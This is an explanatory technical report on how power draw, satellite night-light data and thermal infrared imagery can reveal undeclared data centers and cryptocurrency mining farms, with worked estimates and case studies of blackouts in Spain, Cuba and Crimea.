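# Detecting hidden data centers and cryptocurrency mining farms from power, heat and night lights

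## What computing draws from the grid and gives off as heat

Data centers are buildings that house many computers, and mining farms are sites where many machines earn cryptocurrency by repeated calculation. Both can draw as much electricity as a factory, and both turn almost all of it into heat. A large one is therefore hard to run without leaving physical traces, such as a heavy load on the local grid, warm air or water, outdoor cooling equipment, and sometimes lamps at night. Power companies and police use these traces to look for mining farms that run on stolen or unlicensed electricity. Researchers who study AI governance want to use them for the harder task of checking that nobody operates large amounts of AI computing outside an international agreement. Both uses depend a good deal on how many watts a site draws, how steadily it draws them, and what else nearby draws as much.

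### Power in, heat out

Watts measure both the electrical power a site draws and the rate at which it gives off heat. One watt is one joule of energy per second, a kilowatt (kW) is a thousand watts, and a megawatt (MW) is a million watts. A site's load is the electrical power it draws at a given moment. The energy it uses is that load added up over time, so a machine with a constant load of 3.5 kW uses 84 kilowatt-hours in a day.

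A chip does no mechanical work and stores almost no energy. Its transistors switch by moving tiny charges through circuits with resistance, which heats the silicon. The results leave the building as faint signals in a cable, and TechTarget's *How to calculate data center cooling requirements* treats the power in those data lines as negligible. *Calculating Total Cooling Requirements for Data Centers*, a technical paper from the power equipment maker APC, therefore uses the working rule that computing equipment's heat output in watts equals its power consumption in watts. The other equipment in the building also turns its power into heat. A fan, for example, moves air, which friction then slows and warms.

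Some of the electricity becomes heat before it reaches a chip. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the loss at each step in an AI data center: 2–3% in distribution, 2–4% in the battery-backed supply that bridges short outages, 4–6% in the power supply of each rack (the cabinet that holds the servers), and 8–12% in the regulators next to the chips. Compounded, these losses come to between 15 and 23% of the electricity. This waste makes no difference to an outside observer, because its heat leaves the same site as the heat from the chips.

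IT power is the power that the computing equipment itself uses, excluding cooling and other overheads. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the power of the whole facility divided by its IT power, so a PUE of 1 would mean that all the power went to the computing equipment. (Strictly, Mughees and colleagues define PUE as a ratio of energy used over the same period, usually a year.) In *Large Loads* (2026), a report for the Energy Systems Integration Group, an association of grid engineers, Meier, Wright and colleagues cite an industry average of about 1.56 and 1.09 for Google's own data centers. Some mining companies told them they reach about 1.04, since they spend as little as possible on anything other than mining machines.

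Suppose a meter shows that a site draws a steady 1 MW. If the site is a mining farm with a PUE of 1.04, its machines use about 960 kW. If it is an average data center with a PUE of 1.56, its computers use only about 640 kW, and cooling, losses and lighting take the rest. The PUE therefore matters a great deal when estimating how much computing the site does. It hardly matters when looking only for heat, because both sites give off 1 MW.

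### The machines

A Bitcoin mining machine is a metal box full of application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), chips that perform only one kind of calculation. Bitmain's *S21, Specifications*, the data sheet for a common Chinese-made model, lists a power draw of 3,500 W for a box 40 cm long, 29 cm high and just under 20 cm wide. That is somewhat more than an electric kettle draws, and the machine runs day and night. The power it draws becomes heat, so each S21 needs almost exactly one ton of refrigeration (3,517 W), a unit cooling engineers often use.

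Four older Bitmain machines draw similar amounts of power, between 2.8 and 3.4 kW each. These figures come from multiplying each machine's speed by its energy per calculation, as listed by the mining-services company Luxor (2024). A water-cooled version of the S21 draws more, at 5.36 kW. Rough estimates can use 3 to 3.5 kW per machine.

AI hardware is less uniform, and its computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One unit is the capacity of a single H100, a chip Nvidia released in 2022. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public catalogue of large AI data centers, calculates a chip's H100-equivalents by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit calculations by the H100's, which is about 1.98 quadrillion per second.

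The chip sits in a server with ordinary processors, memory and network equipment, which also draw power. To estimate the power used by all this equipment (IT power), Epoch AI multiplies the chip's rated power by 1.74 for chips from makers other than Nvidia. It then accounts for cooling with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a facility's total power to its IT power. It assumes a PUE of 1.2 at peak load for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. These figures are a little above what the companies' yearly averages would suggest, because cooling uses the most power on hot days.

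Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, or 1.3 kW each. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how to find and control chips under an AI agreement, round to 1 kW. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, one of the largest now running, has 824 MW of IT power and about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, or 0.81 kW per unit. The figure for Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, also among the largest, is 1.27 kW. Across Epoch AI's catalogue, total facility power is about 30% higher than IT power, which would raise the two figures to roughly 1.05 and 1.65 kW. A range of 1 to 1.5 kW per H100-equivalent is therefore a fair rule for today, though newer chips keep lowering it.

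### A ladder of sizes

The table compares four sizes of site. Total load includes cooling and other overheads, and assumes 3 to 3.5 kW per mining machine and a PUE of 1.04, or 1 to 1.5 kW per H100-equivalent. The comparisons in the first three rows come from Koopmanschap and Barten. The one in the last row scales up Epoch AI's estimate that a little under 50 MW could power Albany, a city of about 100,000 people.

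| Site load | Mining machines | H100-equivalents | Ordinary consumer of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kW | about 30 | 70–100 | A mid-size business with refrigeration or round-the-clock equipment |
| 1 MW | about 300 | 700–1,000 | A large hospital, a hotel or a cold-storage warehouse |
| 10 MW | about 3,000 | 7,000–10,000 | A paper mill, a chemical plant or a large university campus |
| 100 MW | about 30,000 | 70,000–100,000 | A city twice the size of Albany, New York |

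Real sites exist at each of these scales. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 American mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. The largest has a capacity of 500 MW. Mughees and colleagues note that Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which by the rule above needed roughly 16 to 24 MW. At the small end, 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

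These sites are unusual more for how little space they need than for their total load. Data centers often have ten or more times the power and cooling per unit of floor area of a typical office building, according to *Data Centers and Telecommunication Facilities*, a chapter in the handbook of ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers. Based on Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, a 10 MW AI site fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, about the floor area of a supermarket. Power density is still rising. Meier and colleagues give 10–15 kW for a traditional rack and 30 kW or more for an AI rack, while Mughees and colleagues give 190 to 230 kW for a rack of Nvidia's recent Vera Rubin system, which is already more than the smallest load on the ladder.

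### Mining, training and answering requests

Two sites with the same load can have very different needs, and the needs decide which traces they leave besides heat.

Mining needs the least infrastructure. Every machine searches for the answer to the same kind of mathematical puzzle and can do so without exchanging data with the others. The S21's Ethernet port has a top speed of 100 megabits per second, slower than many home networks. An owner can put 300 machines in one hall or spread them over thirty cellars and earn about the same. An interruption costs only the income lost while the machines are off, so most miners, Meier and colleagues report, buy neither backup generators nor battery-backed power supplies.

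A mining farm normally runs at full power around the clock, so its load stays nearly constant, while the load of homes and offices rises and falls with people's routines. Miners in Texas do switch off when electricity costs more than the coins it would earn them, or when the grid operator pays them to stop, and they can return from almost no load to full power in 20 seconds to 20 minutes. Miners who steal electricity or buy it at a heavily subsidised rate have much less reason to pause.

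When an AI model is trained, thousands of chips work on a single job and must keep combining their partial results, in cycles that Mughees and colleagues put at roughly 25 to 50 milliseconds. The site needs very fast links between its chips, but its outside connection matters less because most of the traffic stays in the building. Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference to limit large training runs. A group of 128 chips with fast internal links but a very narrow outside connection could still answer questions in text, but it could not take part efficiently in a larger training run. They also warn that methods for distributed training are improving, so several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each might carry out one large run together.

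If one machine fails, the whole training job can stop, so operators periodically save the model's state as a checkpoint and restart from the latest one. Meier and colleagues write that such restarts can happen tens of times a day, and that training centers often do without battery backup for their computers because losing a little progress costs less than buying the batteries. A training site can therefore tolerate interruptions, but less readily than a mining farm, because they leave expensive hardware idle.

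The load of a training site is highly variable over seconds, as Meier and colleagues class it, but over hours it resembles the large and fairly firm industrial load to which Mughees and colleagues compare it. While the chips wait for one another or save a checkpoint, power can fall within seconds to 20–25% of the maximum and then jump back. Most of this variation disappears in an hourly average. An hourly meter would therefore record much the same line for a training site as for a mining farm, while an instrument that samples many times a second would show a difference between them.

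Power use for inference, the work of answering users' requests, rises and falls with user activity. Mughees and colleagues describe clear daily and weekly patterns, with bursts when something attracts many users at once. These patterns may be less clear for a service with few users, or with users spread over many time zones. Because users expect immediate answers, the operator cannot delay the work until power is cheap or available, so reliable electricity matters more than it does in training. But individual requests do not need thousands of chips in one place. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), a paper on planning data centers and power grids together, predicts that the most likely outcome is a mixture, with urgent requests going to small sites near users and heavier work to regional hubs. Inference could therefore spread over many modest buildings, as large training runs so far mostly have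 not.

### What counts as hidden, and what counts as found

A hidden site may be undeclared, disguised or physically concealed. An undeclared site is missing from the records that should list it. It has no licence or registration, and perhaps no electricity contract, but nobody has tried to change how it looks. A disguised site appears in records or to passers-by as some other kind of business. A physically concealed site is out of ordinary view, for instance underground.

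Published estimates of what an observer can find mostly concern facilities that are undeclared but not deliberately hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate their detection limits assuming that nobody is hiding the facility, and they attach large uncertainty to cases where someone is. Disguise and concealment lower the chance of detection, but a 10 MW site must still take in 10 MW of power and get rid of 10 MW of heat wherever it stands.

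Being absent from a public list does not make a site hidden in any of these senses. Epoch AI estimates that its catalogue covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 79%. Much of the rest is probably in ordinary commercial data centers that nobody has catalogued yet.

Finding a site involves three tasks. The observer first has to notice a place that draws more power or gives off more heat than its surroundings would explain. The second task is to identify the load as computing. A steady load is not enough evidence, because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, telephone exchanges, refrigerated stores and factories with continuous processes also draw power evenly through the night. The third task, in a search for AI hardware, is to distinguish it from other computing, such as a mining farm. Koopmanschap and Barten note that even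 at 10 MW, an observer cannot tell from the size of a load whether it comes from AI.

The last task is to establish who runs the site, which can be difficult even after correctly identifying a building as a data center. When Epoch AI's researchers looked for one of Meta's sites in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, they found data centers belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. Knowing the owner may not be enough, because AI companies rent much of their computing from cloud companies under agreements that are often secret. Epoch AI says that even a perfect analysis of a site can fail to show who uses it and how much of it they use.

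## Night lights: what satellites record and why server halls barely show

Three American weather satellites photograph nearly every inhabited place on Earth each night, and NASA publishes the data free within hours. This makes night light an easy trace to check, even in places that no inspector can enter, but it is one of the weakest for finding computing because servers need no light to work. The images show power cuts well, and they can give a few indirect hints of where a large hidden load might be.

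### What the instrument records

The satellites Suomi NPP, NOAA-20 and NOAA-21 each carry a Visible Infrared Imaging Radiometer Suite (VIIRS), which has a channel called the Day/Night Band that records very faint light. According to NASA's *NASA Night-light Imagery Tracks US Energy Transition, Global Volatility* (2026), the smallest source the band can detect is about the size of a toll booth on a dark highway. The band covers wavelengths from 0.5 to 0.9 micrometres, from green through red into the near infrared. It doesn't record blue light, so a white LED lamp appears dimmer to it than an older orange street lamp that looks equally bright to the eye.

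Each pixel covers a square of ground 742 m on a side, according to the *Black Marble User Guide (Collection 2.0)* (Wang, Román and colleagues, 2024). NASA then places the readings on a grid with cells of about 500 m at the equator, but the finer grid adds no detail. A server hall and the village beside it can easily share a pixel. The satellites pass over at about 1:30 a.m. local time, when shops have closed and most homes are dark, so they miss lights that are on only in the evening.

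The readings are in nanowatts per square centimetre per steradian (nW/cm²/sr), a unit of radiance. A nanowatt is a billionth of a watt. A steradian measures how wide a cone of directions the light spreads into, and the whole sky above a flat field covers about 6.3 steradians. A VIIRS pixel has an area of about 5.5 billion square centimetres, so a reading of 1 means that the ground in it sends about 5.5 watts of light per steradian toward the satellite. If that ground scatters light like a matte surface, it sends about 17 watts upward in all, roughly what a car park reflects from a few bright floodlights.

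In March 2017, a team in Puerto Rico tested how faint a source the instrument can detect. On a moonless night, they shone 16 watts of light onto a 30-square-metre reflective target in dark farmland, which reflected roughly 13 watts upward. Wang and colleagues report that the pixel brightened by 0.43 nW/cm²/sr, slightly better than the detection limit of 0.5 the team was aiming for.

However, the team knew where and when to look. Without that knowledge, a light that faint would be hard to tell from noise. *Spatiotemporal Characterization of VIIRS Night Light* (Small, 2021) compared monthly averages for 2019 and 2020 across Eurasia and North America. Bright places hardly changed from month to month, while dim ones varied a great deal, especially below about 3 nW/cm²/sr. Small suggests that much of this variation comes from the conditions under which the satellite took the images, so the lamps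 may have been steady.

### The corrections in Black Marble

Black Marble is NASA's set of night-light products made from VIIRS data. A raw reading includes light scattered by the air and, for about half of each lunar cycle, moonlight reflected from the ground. The Black Marble software flags cloudy pixels, subtracts the scattered light, and scales up the rest to correct for light the air absorbed. It then subtracts the moonlight, which it estimates from the Moon's phase and position and from about 16 days of daytime images that show how strongly each patch of ground reflects light from different angles. The remainder is an estimate of the light that people produce.

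These corrections don't remove the effects of snow and viewing angle. Snow reflects more lamplight upward, so the same street looks brighter in winter. A dense city centre can look much brighter from overhead than from the side. Wang and colleagues therefore publish separate monthly averages for different viewing angles and for snow-covered ground.

How the software handles gaps and odd readings can also hide a power cut. Where cloud blocks the view, one version of the daily product repeats the value from the latest clear night, so a town can appear lit after its power has failed. A separate data layer records the value's age, which lets careful users catch this. The monthly averages leave out readings far from a pixel's usual range, which removes stray flashes but can also remove a one-night blackout. Anyone looking for short outages has to use the daily data.

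The other widely used set of VIIRS maps comes from the Earth Observation Group at the Colorado School of Mines. The group notes in *See the World at Night* that its monthly maps have less coverage of the north in summer because the nights there are short.

### Light is not load

The Day/Night Band measures light that escapes upward shortly after midnight, not electricity use. Across whole cities, the two tend to rise together because bigger or richer cities have more street lamps as well as more refrigerators, pumps and air conditioners. *Exploring the Relation between NPP-VIIRS Nighttime Lights and Carbon Footprint* (Abdul Gafoor, Cho and Al Shehhi, 2023) reports a correlation of about 0.7 between light and electricity use in the United Arab Emirates. It also cites a study of 14 provinces in southern China in which light accounted for about 87% of the variation in monthly electricity use.

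The Emirates figure is based on yearly electricity totals from 2012 to 2020, when electricity use and night light both mostly grew. Two growing quantities will correlate even if they are barely related. Comparing seasons is a harder test. Abdul Gafoor and colleagues found less light in summer than in winter, although the country's electricity demand peaks in summer because of air conditioning. So even in an ordinary city, a large electrical load can rise and fall without a matching change in light.

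In a server hall, the link between power use and light almost disappears. A windowless hall might draw 10 MW but have only 20 kW of lamps in its yard. If the lamps turn 40% of their power into light and the ground reflects 15% of that, about 1.2 kW escapes upward. That is about 90 times as much as in the Puerto Rico test, and the pixel value should be around 40 nW/cm²/sr. The missing blue light, or a yard that straddles two pixels, might halve this figure, but the site would still be easy to see.

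A village with 200 street lamps of 100 watts each, or 20 kW in total, would look the same. The computers add nothing to the reading, so if the owner doubled their number or switched them all off, the pixel's brightness would not change as long as the yard lamps stayed on. An analyst who estimated the site's load from the ratio of light to electricity in ordinary towns would rank it among the district's smallest electricity consumers, although it is one of the largest.

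The hall's heat does not show up in the Day/Night Band either. Walls and exhaust air at 30 to 50 °C radiate mostly at wavelengths around 10 micrometres, more than ten times longer than any the band covers. Other instruments measure that radiation.

### How well night lights map power cuts

Detecting power outages is the best-tested use of these images in the study of electricity. Arora, Ceferino and Dobler (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Detecting Disaster-Induced Power Outages Globally via Satellite Observations*, compared daily night lights with records of how many customers had lost power. They built their model on data from four American hurricanes (Irma, Michael, Ida and Ian), each of which cut off more than a million customers. In the model, a classifier first identifies areas where more than 5% of customers have no power, and a second model then estimates the share of customers without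 power in those areas only.

Arora and colleagues then tried the model on Hurricane Fiona in Puerto Rico, which they had kept out of the training data, and used it to track outages after the earthquakes in Turkey in 2023 and Myanmar in 2025. They needed the 5% cut-off because noise and cloud interfere with the signal, but a disturbance as small as a single overloaded transformer darkening a few streets would usually fall below it.

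The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows how much a night-light image depends on when it is taken. The grid failed around midday, and by evening Spain had restored more than half of the lost electricity. The satellite image was taken in the early hours of 29 April. In *Blackout in Andalusia* (Hansen, 2025), NASA's Ranjay Shrestha describes most cities as lit again by then, with rural areas still dark, above all in Andalusia and in the south and east of Granada province. Clouds were mostly offshore and hid little. The image is good for showing where power was slow to return, but a reader who had only the image would mistake one of Europe's largest blackouts for a regional one.

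Cuba's shortage in 2026 lasted long enough to compare night lights over weeks. After the United States blocked oil shipments to the island, Krishna Karra and Stephen Wicary of Bloomberg compared Black Marble data with the historical average. Light in eastern cities such as Santiago de Cuba and Holguín had fallen by as much as 50%, according to summaries by the data-visualisation site FlowingData and CiberCuba's *Cuba is dimming* (2026). Central Havana largely stayed lit while the city's eastern suburbs darkened, according to a passage from the Bloomberg article quoted by the economics blog MishTalk.

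Cuba also had shorter power failures. CIRA, a satellite research institute at Colorado State University, published before-and-after images of the Havana area for the night of 4 March (*Power Blackouts in Western Cuba*, 2026) and of nationwide failures later that month (*Nighttime View of Power Blackouts in Cuba*, 2026; *Second Nationwide Blackout in Cuba in a Week*, 2026). The images clearly show the blackouts, but they do not measure how much electricity was lost. Bloomberg's 50% figure does not either, because it measures a fall in light.

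From spring 2026, Ukrainian forces struck occupied Crimea's fuel supply and then its substations. *Crimea Blackout Seen from VIIRS Nighttime Lights* (Zhizhin and Bazilian, 2026) examined the area around Sevastopol and Simferopol, using passes by all three VIIRS satellites and a baseline from July 2025. The study excluded cloudy pixels and those with a baseline radiance below 10 nW/cm²/sr. On the night of 5 July 2026, between 60 and 75% of the remaining pixels were severely dimmed, meaning they had lost at least 80% of their light.

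Meduza's *Satellite images reveal Crimea’s deepening energy crisis* (2026) covers the whole peninsula and compares conditions there with those in April. Its *Electricity consumption in occupied Crimea nearly halves in July* (2026) reports an analysis by the Russian outlet The Bell, based on the hourly consumption that energy companies planned and bid for a day ahead.

| Measure | Area | Date in 2026 | Compared with | Fall |
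|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Whole peninsula | 3 July | April 2026 | 83% |
| Light | Sevastopol–Simferopol area | Night of 5 July | July 2025 | 75–83% |
| Planned electricity use | Crimea | 1–20 July | Same days of 2025 | 42% |
| Planned electricity use | Sevastopol | 1–20 July | Same days of 2025 | 22% |

Light fell much further than electricity, partly because the light figures describe some of the worst nights while the electricity figures are averages over 20 days. But even on 8 July, a better night, the peninsula was only about a third as bright as in April. Local authorities had also cut street lighting to save power, which removes a lot of light but little load. Meduza mentions this and warns that light does not track consumption closely, yet it also translates the 83% drop in light into one apartment in six having power. That inference doesn't hold, because the satellite passes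 on 5 July came at around 2 or 3 a.m. local time, when most people with electricity would have had their lamps off.

The two studies of light also disagree. In Meduza's data, Sevastopol and Simferopol never fell below half of their normal brightness, while Zhizhin and Bazilian found a loss of at least three-quarters for the area that contains both. The different baselines and the smaller settlements inside the rectangle may explain some of this. Meduza's analysts also averaged over several days to get around cloud, which would soften the effect of a single very dark night. Because outages followed a schedule of three hours on and three hours off, a satellite that passed an hour later could have recorded different streets as dark. The region certainly lost light, but the percentage for any one city is much less certain. *USF disabled 267 power nodes in occupied territories* (2026) later compared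 July and August with the same months of 2025 and found lost light along the whole southern coast.

None of these maps shows the cause of an outage. In *Tracking electricity losses and their perceived causes*, Kerber, Duncan and colleagues (2023) mapped the March 2019 blackouts in Caracas and used Twitter posts to learn whom people blamed, but the posts did not show what had failed. A dark district in Iran, where illegal mining and blackouts occur together, could be short of power because of miners, a lack of fuel or a broken transformer.

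### Indirect hints of a hidden load

No published study appears to have located a mining farm or a data center from its night lights. The possible uses are indirect, and each pattern an observer might look for has common causes unrelated to computing.

One such pattern is a new light in a place that used to be dark. A large site needs a road, a fence and usually some lamps, and construction crews may light the site before any computers arrive. In an unpopulated area, this light could narrow an analyst's search to about half a kilometre, and daylight images would then show what stands there.

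The difficulty is the number of new lights. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Satellite imagery reveals increasing volatility in human night-time activity*, analysed 1.16 million daily Black Marble images from 2014 to 2022. They recorded an abrupt change only when 14 usable observations in a row departed from a pixel's expected pattern, and they ignored changes smaller than 1 nW/cm²/sr or shorter than about a month. Brightening over the period added light equal to 34% of the 2014 total, and dimming took away 18%, for a net rise of 16%. (NASA's summary gives 34% as the overall increase, but that is the brightening alone.)

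Abrupt changes over the study period covered about 2.05 million square kilometres, counting a place again each time it changed, and roughly 65% of them were brightenings. At the study's cell size of 0.21 square kilometres, that is about 700,000 newly brightened cells a year worldwide. Many are neighbours lit by the same project, and a search of one country's deserts would have far fewer to check. Li and colleagues attribute more than half of abrupt brightening to non-residential development and electrification, a group that would include a data center under construction along with factories, warehouses and villages getting their first street lamps. In Vietnam they also found dragon fruit farms, which growers light at night.

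Another pattern is a district that grows darker while its electricity supply stays the same. If a substation still delivers 10 MW every night but the district gives off half as much light as a year ago, something that emits no light may be using the power that lamps and homes used before. The method needs supply records as well as images, so it is mainly useful to a power company or a government that already has the meters.

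Even then the inference is weak. France lost 33% of its night light between 2014 and 2022, which Li and colleagues attribute to LED lamps and to policies against light pollution and wasted energy. Street lamps are such a small part of most districts' load that a town can replace all of them and barely change the substation's total. Light in Crimea also fell much further than electricity did, and the difference can be explained without hidden computers. In war zones the comparison can also fail in the opposite direction, because generators and solar panels keep some lamps on when the grid delivers nothing.

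Oil companies often burn off gas that they cannot sell, and a generator beside the well could use that gas to run computers. VIIRS Nightfire, another product of the Earth Observation Group, finds these flares from infrared images taken at night. In a poster for HAQAST, a NASA team that helps outside users work with satellite data, Friedland and Holloway explain that Nightfire estimates the temperature, radiant heat and area of each source. The Earth Observation Group monitors more than 20,000 sites every night. Flames are hot enough to detect this way, but a server hall is far too cool. To remove flares from their data, Abdul Gafoor and colleagues used a cut-off of 1,200 kelvin, or about 930 °C.

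A flare that burns 28,000 cubic metres of gas a day (about a million cubic feet) releases some 12 MW of heat. A gas generator that turned 35 to 40% of this into electricity would supply 4 to 5 MW, enough for more than a thousand mining machines. A catalogue of flares therefore also shows where computing could run without a grid connection. But a burning flare shows only that gas is available. If the owner sent the gas to a generator, the flare would shrink or go out, so the sign to look for is a flare that fades while the oil field keeps producing.

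Flares fade for many other reasons. Li and colleagues attribute 46% of all abrupt dimming worldwide to reduced flaring, which they explain by government rules, new gas pipelines and plants, and changes in drilling activity. To tell a mining farm from a new pipeline, an analyst would have to look for generators and rows of containers at the well site.

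## Heat seen from satellites and drones

Some satellites carry instruments that measure the heat of a server hall, which night-light cameras do not detect. Every surface emits thermal infrared light, and emits more of it as it warms, so a large computing site should appear as a warm patch in a thermal image. The patch is much fainter than one would expect from the site's power use, because nearly all the heat leaves in moving air. Roofs and car parks warmed by the sun also make it harder to distinguish.

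### From infrared light to temperature

A surface radiates εσT⁴ watts per square metre, where T is its temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273), σ is the constant 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and ε is its emissivity, the fraction it radiates of what an ideal emitter would at the same temperature. A roof with an emissivity of 0.95 radiates about 381 watts per square metre at 17 °C and 436 at 27 °C.

Air absorbs much of this light. It is fairly clear in two ranges of wavelength, the mid-wave infrared at about 3 to 5 micrometres and the long-wave infrared at about 8 to 13, so thermal satellites work in one or the other. What reaches the sensor is a radiance, the same kind of quantity as in a night-light image:

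L = τ [ε B(T) + (1 − ε) L↓] + L↑

Here B(T) is the radiance of an ideal emitter at temperature T, given by Planck's law. The surface emits a fraction ε (its emissivity) of that radiance and reflects a little of the sky's infrared glow, L↓. The air transmits a fraction τ of the total and adds its own upward glow, L↑. Software estimates the three air terms from weather data, takes the emissivity from a map or a rule of thumb, and solves for T. Without these corrections, the result is a "brightness temperature", which is often several degrees too low.

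Emissivity is a common source of error. Plants, soil and concrete mostly lie between 0.92 and 0.98, while bare metal can be below 0.3. Analysts often estimate emissivity from plant cover. *Dynamics of Urban Heat Island in Lafia, Nasarawa State of Nigeria* (2025), for example, calculates how much of each pixel is vegetation when converting brightness temperature to surface temperature. This works tolerably for fields and suburbs, but plant cover doesn't show whether an industrial roof is painted or bare. An error of 0.01 in emissivity shifts the calculated temperature by about half a degree. A bare metal roof can appear tens of degrees too cold, because the sensor mostly receives radiation from the cold sky reflected off the metal.

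Temperature differences within one image are more reliable than the absolute temperatures. *HeatMat* (2026) simulated surface temperatures in a district of Detroit and compared them with a Landsat image from 27 July 2024. The simulation matched the pattern of warm and cool areas well, but not the absolute temperatures. The paper attributes this mismatch to the Landsat image, which was not corrected for atmospheric effects or emissivity.

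The sun is the biggest disturbance by day, delivering up to about 1,000 watts to each square metre of roof. Built surfaces can become 20 to 35 °C hotter than grass on a sunny day, according to the blogger Andy Masley. In a light breeze, a warm outdoor surface loses at least 10 to 15 watts per square metre for each degree of extra temperature, by an engineering rule Masley uses. A stronger wind removes more heat, so the same machinery looks cooler on a windy night. Cloud blocks thermal infrared, so the sensor records the cold top of the cloud instead.

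### Landsat, ECOSTRESS and HotSat

The three thermal instruments most useful for this work differ greatly in how much detail they record and how much ground they cover.

| | Landsat 8 and 9 | ECOSTRESS | HotSat-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | US government | NASA | SatVu, a British company |
| Pixel size | 100 m | About 70 m | 3.5 m |
| Infrared range | Long-wave | Long-wave | Mid-wave |
| Return to the same place | Every 16 days for each satellite | Every few days, at varying hours | When a customer orders an image |
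| Status in late 2026 | Working | Working | On sale since 29 June 2026 |

Landsat has the longest and most consistent record, and its data are free. Its two satellites together pass over each place every eight days, at around 10 in the morning. The US Geological Survey publishes the thermal images on a 30 m grid to match Landsat's other bands, which makes them look sharper than they are. Landsat takes night images only of selected places.

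ECOSTRESS, an instrument on the International Space Station, was built to study how plants use water. Its original pixels are about 35 by 70 m and its view is about 400 km wide, according to LP DAAC's *ECOSTRESS L1 User Guide* (2022). NASA JPL's *ECOSTRESS FAQ* (2024) explains that the instrument passes over a place at a different time of day on each visit because the station's orbit drifts relative to the sun. It therefore regularly collects night images. The orbit limits it to latitudes below 53.6°, a range that includes Iran and all of Africa but not Scandinavia.

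Coverage within that band is uneven. NASA prioritizes the continental United States and twelve climate zones of 1,000 by 1,000 km, according to *LP DAAC FAQ* by wxedward (2025) of NASA's user services. Operators must command the instrument to record other regions. ECOSTRESS can stay on the station until 2029. The team asked NASA in April 2026 to extend the mission and received positive feedback, according to NASA JPL's *ECOSTRESS April/May Community Updates Digest* (2026). The ECOSTRESS total has since risen from 620,000 scenes to more than 670,000.

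HotSat-2 records far finer detail than Landsat. Nearly 30 of its pixels fit along one side of a Landsat pixel, and about 800 fit inside it. SatVu's chief executive, Anthony Baker, said in The National's *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings* (2026) that HotSat can pick out a vehicle where Landsat can pick out a building. The headline is an exaggeration, because a thermal camera measures heat only from outer surfaces. Heat from inside a building shows up only where it has warmed a wall, roof or vent.

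The mid-wave range has advantages for finding machinery. Its shorter wavelength lets a telescope of a given size form a sharper image. Radiance also rises faster with temperature, by about 4% per degree at 4 micrometres compared with 1.5% at around 11, so hot equipment stands out more. But reflected sunlight also contains mid-wave infrared and can make up a sizeable part of a daytime reading. *Satellite*, an entry in the World Meteorological Organization's database, lists an orbit that crosses the equator at noon. The satellite's other pass comes around midnight, which is much better for finding machinery.

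SatVu launched HotSat-2 on 30 March 2026. Its predecessor failed in December 2023 after about six months of operation. *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (SatNews, 2026) reports that the company plans another launch later in the year and ten or more satellites within two to three years, which could together observe an important site up to 20 times a day, far more often than one satellite can. *Hydrosat Advances Sovereign Thermal Imaging Offering with Complementary Nyktòs and Osiris Programs* (Faleti, 2026) reports that Hydrosat, a competitor, is also developing high-resolution thermal satellites for military and intelligence customers.

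A HotSat scene covers 16 square kilometres, according to SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026). Iran has an area of about 1.65 million square kilometres, so surveying it once would take roughly 100,000 scenes. The satellite is therefore suited to checking sites that other evidence has already made suspicious. On the same sales page, SatVu promises oversight "regardless of weather", but a thermal camera in orbit cannot see the ground through cloud.

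### A 10 MW site in one pixel

A 10 MW site in a building of 2,000 square metres, the size given earlier for a modern AI facility, gives off 5,000 watts of heat per square metre of floor, about five times the intensity of full sunlight. If all of this heat radiated from the roof, the building would be very hot and any thermal satellite would detect it.

Almost none of a data center's heat leaves as radiation from the roof. Fans blow it out in air or, at some sites, evaporating water carries it away. If the whole roof, with its cooling equipment, is 10 °C warmer than its surroundings (27 °C instead of 17 °C), the formula above gives an extra 55 watts of radiation per square metre. Over a roof of 2,000 square metres, that is 110 kW, or about 1% of the 10 MW of heat.

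The rest of the heat leaves in a plume of warm air. Arizona State University researchers measured the exhaust of air-cooled data centers near Phoenix at 14 to 25 °F (about 8 to 14 °C) above the outside air, according to the university's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026). A site that removes 10 MW of heat with exhaust 10 °C warmer than the outside air must blow out about a tonne of air every second. Satellites barely detect this air because they measure at wavelengths where air is nearly transparent.

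Each pixel then averages the building's radiation with that of its surroundings. A Landsat pixel covers 10,000 square metres, so the building fills a fifth of it, and a 10 °C rise across the building raises the pixel's average by 2 °C. A 1 MW site with the same power density needs only 200 square metres and raises the average by 0.2 °C. The table gives the same calculation for other pixel sizes, including the 500 m grid used in some research on data centers.

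| Pixel size | Rise from a 10 MW site (2,000 m²) | Rise from a 1 MW site (200 m²) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 0.08 °C | 0.008 °C |
| 100 m (Landsat) | 2 °C | 0.2 °C |
| 70 m (ECOSTRESS) | 4 °C | 0.4 °C |
| 3.5 m (HotSat-2) | 10 °C, over about 160 pixels | 10 °C, over about 16 pixels |

These figures are favourable because they assume that the building lies within one large pixel and that its whole roof is warm. A building split evenly between two pixels would produce half the rise in each. The outer surface of an insulated building may be close to the temperature of the night air, with only the fans, coils and transformers clearly warmer. A HotSat image could still show these as separate spots, but Landsat would blend them into their cooler surroundings.

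Even 2 °C is a small difference in thermal imaging. An emissivity error of 0.04 or an ordinary car park in the sun produces a difference of the same size. The 0.2 °C from a 1 MW site is well below that.

### The Rockdale and Atlanta images

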